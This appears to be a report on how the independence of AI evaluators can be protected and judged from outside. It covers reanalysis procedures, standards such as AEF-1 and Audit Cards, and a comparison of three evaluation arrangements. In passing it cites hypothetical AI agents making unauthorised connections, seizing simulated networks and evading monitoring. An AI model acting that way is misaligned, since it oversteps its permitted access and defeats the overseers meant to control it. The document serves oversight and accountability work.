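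A reply shouldn't rely on evidence the evaluator has never seen. Otherwise, a developer could withhold a helpful log during the evaluation and produce it at the end, when nobody has time to check it. If the log is genuine and important, the evaluator can delay publication to examine it.

The timetable shouldn't delay urgent warnings. If the agents are still making unauthorised connections, the argument over wording can wait.

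### When to bring in a new team

If a sponsor still disputes the method or the calculations, it can ask for a reanalysis. The original report should still be published on time and stay in force during the reanalysis. Otherwise, a developer facing a costly safeguard could request a reanalysis just to postpone the safeguard, and would gain more the longer the reanalysis took.

The appointing authority should choose the new team, preferably as the Health Effects Institute did, by considering competence first and conflicts of interest second. The original evaluator should answer the new team's questions and have a right of reply, but shouldn't supervise the team. Money reserved at the start can pay for the work, so that a small sponsor can afford to challenge a large one.

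The sponsors also have to agree in advance on what counts as a different result. A change from 1.26 to 1.28 was clearly unimportant, but small changes matter near a threshold. If safeguards become compulsory when a model takes control of 10 simulated networks, and the first team counts 11 and the second 9, each sponsor will prefer a different count. The agreement could keep the safeguards in place until a third test, or name one team's count as final.

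The new team should start by repeating the original analysis on the same records, then try reasonable alternative methods. This will reveal calculation errors and choices that happened to favour one side. It won't reveal that the developer left out some of the logs, because the new team will have the same incomplete set. If the dispute is about missing logs, the team needs new records or a fresh test of the model.

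### When the data cannot be shared

The procedure depends on letting someone else see the evidence. The air pollution researchers had a strong reason to keep their data private but could still let a second team examine it under strict conditions. An AI developer can likewise let a second team inspect its records on site, as happens in patent lawsuits. It may refuse, though, because the records describe an unfixed security flaw, contain customers' data, or would be valuable to a rival that the team also works for.

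There may also be no substitute for the missing data. The reanalysis team could not audit the pollution measurements in the American Cancer Society study, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same results. But nobody outside an AI developer has a second set of its internal logs. Rerunning the model can help test its capabilities, but can't establish what it did on a particular day. If the developer has deleted that version, rerunning it isn't possible either.

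Without access to the evidence, the later steps lose most of their value. If a developer says the evaluator misread the logs and the evaluator denies it, the other sponsors can't tell who is right. A joint statement has the same weakness if only one of the two experts has seen the evidence.

The agreement can at least prevent a developer from gaining by refusing to admit a new team. If the developer disputes a finding but refuses a new team, the original finding should stand. If the regulator disputes a finding that favours the developer and the developer refuses a new team, the report should mark the finding as unconfirmed, and the developer shouldn't be able to use it to satisfy a safety requirement. A developer with a sound reason for secrecy will sometimes lose out under this rule, so the custodian should first look for a way to give narrower access, such as letting one approved reanalyst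 read the disputed records in a locked room.

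## Judging from outside whether an evaluator was independent

Most readers never see the disputed records, the evaluator's drafts or its contract. They have only the published report and whatever terms the sponsors chose to announce. These can't prove that an evaluator was independent, but readers can use them to check how much freedom it formally had and to look for signs of interference. Since 2025, researchers and evaluators have proposed several criteria that help with this.

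### What each yardstick covers

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for individual evaluations, in 2025. The speakers listed for the forum's launch included staff from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Adan and colleagues summarise the standard's minimum conditions. The evaluator should be able to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, examine its internal workings. The evaluator should also have enough time and computing power, control the scope, the methods and the presentation of its results, and be open about its methods.

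An evaluator can fall short of AEF-1 without any sponsor interfering. Adan and colleagues applied it to eight evaluations that involved African evaluators and found that none documented all the conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Funding, rather than a provider's terms, limited the two that came closest.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), the open letter of September 2026, applies to companies that host embedded evaluators. Besides the limits on ownership, other business and contingent payment, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their access and the broader terms of their work. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security or public safety. Evaluators could talk to staff one-on-one and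 go directly to the board, and would have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding they could count on after an unflattering finding.

A reader can compare announced terms with this list. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, for example, fall short on private conversations with staff.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of background facts to publish with every evaluation. A card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. "Integrity" here means how the sponsor chose the auditors and how they were paid. The card should also state the auditors' assumptions, the limits of their findings and the reasons for their choices.

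Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on each of these points, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about how the auditors were chosen or paid. The three that scored a point were developers' own papers, two from Google and one from Cohere, while the reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how the auditors behaved. Some evaluators now disclose more. SecureBio's policy, for instance, is to disclose in every public report whether it received funding and to say when its access was insufficient.

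The fourth yardstick measures how much confidence an audit can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, before that autumn's embedded assessments, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in practice. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

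An audit report would state its level, scope, reasoning and conclusions, and the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid. Those conditions help outsiders because a sound finding in March may no longer apply after the developer changes the model in April. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to use standard terms of engagement so that they can't shop for a favourable auditor.

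The PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework, which Adan and colleagues published in November 2026, separates authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it depends on. An evaluator that writes the tests may still be unable to run them, repeat them or continue after the next model comes out. Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects and found that control of the design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

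### Agreement, differences and the missing second sponsor

Information about the evaluator's access is essential under all five yardsticks, since readers can't interpret "we found no problem" without knowing where the evaluator looked. Payment by a developer is not disqualifying in itself under any of them, and evaluators' own policies are similar. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* states that Apollo generally asks for fair market pay from the organisations it works for. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it also refuses grants or investments from those organisations outside the evaluation contract.

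The agreement between the yardsticks is less impressive than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce led the writing of AEF-1, co-wrote the paper on assurance levels and signed the open letter. Robert Trager of Oxford worked on the assurance levels and PAAI, and signed the letter. Evaluators know what goes wrong in practice, but they also stand to gain from generous terms. Adan and colleagues add that the organisations drafting minimum standards have mostly been those that already have the resources to meet them.

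The same evaluation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a developer picks an evaluator, pays it $2 million and deletes a chapter of its report, and the evaluator discloses all of this. The report would do well on an audit card, which is based on disclosure, but badly under the open letter, which requires the evaluator to have editorial control. An evaluator could also have enough access to reach a high assurance level but be unable to publish its findings.

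None of the yardsticks, as published or as Adan and colleagues describe them, has rules for one evaluator whose sponsors want different answers. The open letter covers the reverse case, encouraging several evaluators at one company to explain where their conclusions differ. Brundage and colleagues would sometimes give a regulator the full report, but they don't discuss what happens if the regulator and the company both want it changed. PAAI comes closest, because it considers pressure from whoever supplies the infrastructure as well as from the developer, but Adan and colleagues used it to study government institutes that were cooperating rather than opposed.

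Readers can judge independence better by asking each question about every sponsor separately. For example, instead of asking whether the evaluator had editorial control, they can ask whether the developer could change the text and whether the regulator could. They should also ask which findings all the sponsors would have liked to avoid, because having a second sponsor does not protect those findings from pressure.

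### Signs to look for

Readers should first check who could veto the evaluator's appointment, and on what grounds. If the public terms name the evaluator but don't explain the choice, readers should assume the sponsors may have chosen someone they expected to be sympathetic.

The largest sponsor's share of the evaluator's income is harder to find. Nonprofits often name their donors without giving amounts, and a large firm's accounts may not show how much its evaluation team earns from one client. Readers also need to know how quickly the sponsor could withdraw its support. Adan and colleagues rated the evaluators' independence as partial for IrokoBench, a set of tests for AI in African languages, which depended on short-term credits from five providers. They rated independence as high for Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for the computing in its study with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation.

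Much of that difference comes from how Adan and colleagues classify support. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits as something the provider can withdraw. The distinction is still useful, because five sponsors who can all leave next month may give an evaluator less security than one who has already paid for three years.

An evaluator is more likely to be independent if its report lists the requests for evidence that sponsors refused and explains how the refusals affected the findings. A report that mentions no refusals is harder to interpret. The sponsors may have granted every request, the evaluator may have asked for little, or its contract may have barred it from disclosing refusals. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records can also undermine its independence, so it helps to check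 who keeps them after the evaluation ends.

Changes after a sponsor's review are normal, and most will favour the sponsor that requested them. A changed number is therefore not alarming if the evaluator cites a record that supports it. A change from "inadequate" to "could be improved" with no new evidence cited is more worrying. Outsiders can't tell which kind of change took place without a correction log or an earlier draft.

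Missing dissents matter most in long reports on disputed subjects. Suppose each of a panel's ten members has a 10% chance of disagreeing with any contested finding, independently of the others. The chance that nobody disagrees is about 35% for one finding, but about 0.5% across five. Members of real panels persuade each other, so unanimity will be more common than this. But if a long report on a divisive question contains no disagreement, readers should check whether the rules allowed members to record any.

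One of the more useful signs of independence is a past finding that displeased a sponsor who could have punished the evaluator for it. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so its finding that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research is some evidence of METR's independence. Criticism of a company that gives an evaluator nothing would be weaker evidence.

An evaluator's whole record is a better guide to its independence than one famous example. If one model in five deserved an unwelcome finding, an honest evaluator would have about a 1% chance of publishing 20 favourable reports in a row. Such a record can have innocent explanations, such as developers fixing problems before publication, but a good evaluator would mention the fixes.

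### Why displeasing everyone proves little

An evaluator can displease all its sponsors by splitting the difference, so complaints from both sides don't show that it got the answer right, though evaluators sometimes take them that way. Suppose a developer hopes to hear that its monitoring misses 2% of a model's attempts to evade it, while the regulator expects 30%. The evaluator measures 28% but reports "about 15%" to avoid a fight. Both sponsors complain, even though the evaluator has misreported its result. If it had reported 28%, the regulator would have been satisfied.

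Complaints from both sponsors can be a reason to doubt an evaluator's independence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that an evaluator follows the evidence and a 20% chance that it compromises between its sponsors' positions. If a finding based on the evidence would annoy both sponsors 30% of the time, and a compromise would annoy both 90% of the time, the reader's confidence that the evaluator follows the evidence should fall to 57% on learning that both are annoyed. With other assumptions it could rise, so the reader can't conclude much from the complaints alone.

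Sponsors may also complain about one part of a report and be relieved about another. Two rival developers might both object to how an evaluator ranked their models, but be glad that it never examined whether the industry's tests work. A developer can complain loudly about a report it considers harmless, because complaining makes the evaluator look tough.

Readers learn more by checking whether the report contains enough evidence to explain why the answer is 28% and not 15%. If the evidence is secret, they can look for a reanalysis by a team that no sponsor chose alone.

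### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the signs to two arrangements with several sponsors or interested parties: the International AI Safety Report and the panel that was to verify AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which has a single sponsor, for comparison. "Not shown" means that the main public documents leave the point open.

| Sign | International AI Safety Report | Microsoft-OpenAI panel | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
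|---|---|---|---|
| Who could veto the appointment | The UK commissioned the chair, who picks the writers; governments nominate only their own advisers | Not shown | OpenAI chose Apollo; whether it could reject individual staff is not shown |
| Largest sponsor's share of income | Not shown; the UK and Mila share the secretariat's work | Not shown | Not shown |
| Refused requests for evidence | Mostly not applicable, because the writers use existing research | None known; no sign that the panel formed | Apollo may disclose a refusal to attest; actual refusals not shown |
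| Changes after sponsor review | The chair decides which comments to adopt; the effect on the text is not shown | No report to change | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; actual changes not shown |
| Missing dissents | The 2024 rules allowed signed objections; whether they still apply is not shown | Voting rule not shown | Whether team members may publish a dissent is not shown |
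| Past finding that displeased a sponsor | Not shown | None | Not shown for this pilot |

The International AI Safety Report offers the best protection against any single government, because no government can block a sentence. But its writers needed less protection than Apollo's team, since no sponsor controls most of the research they summarise. Above all, outsiders have to trust the chair, who has wide powers. The secretariat could make the chair easier to trust by publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, which would show whether governments or companies had softened the text.

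Apollo's terms are more specific about what its sponsor may remove, even though Apollo has only one sponsor. Readers can therefore compare Apollo's reports with those terms. The comparison wouldn't show whether OpenAI is an important source of Apollo's income, but Apollo could show this by publishing the percentage that comes from OpenAI.

The nearly empty Microsoft-OpenAI column isn't evidence of bias. But while the plan stood, outsiders could reasonably have withheld judgement on whether the experts would be independent until the companies disclosed who would choose them, who would pay them and how they would vote.
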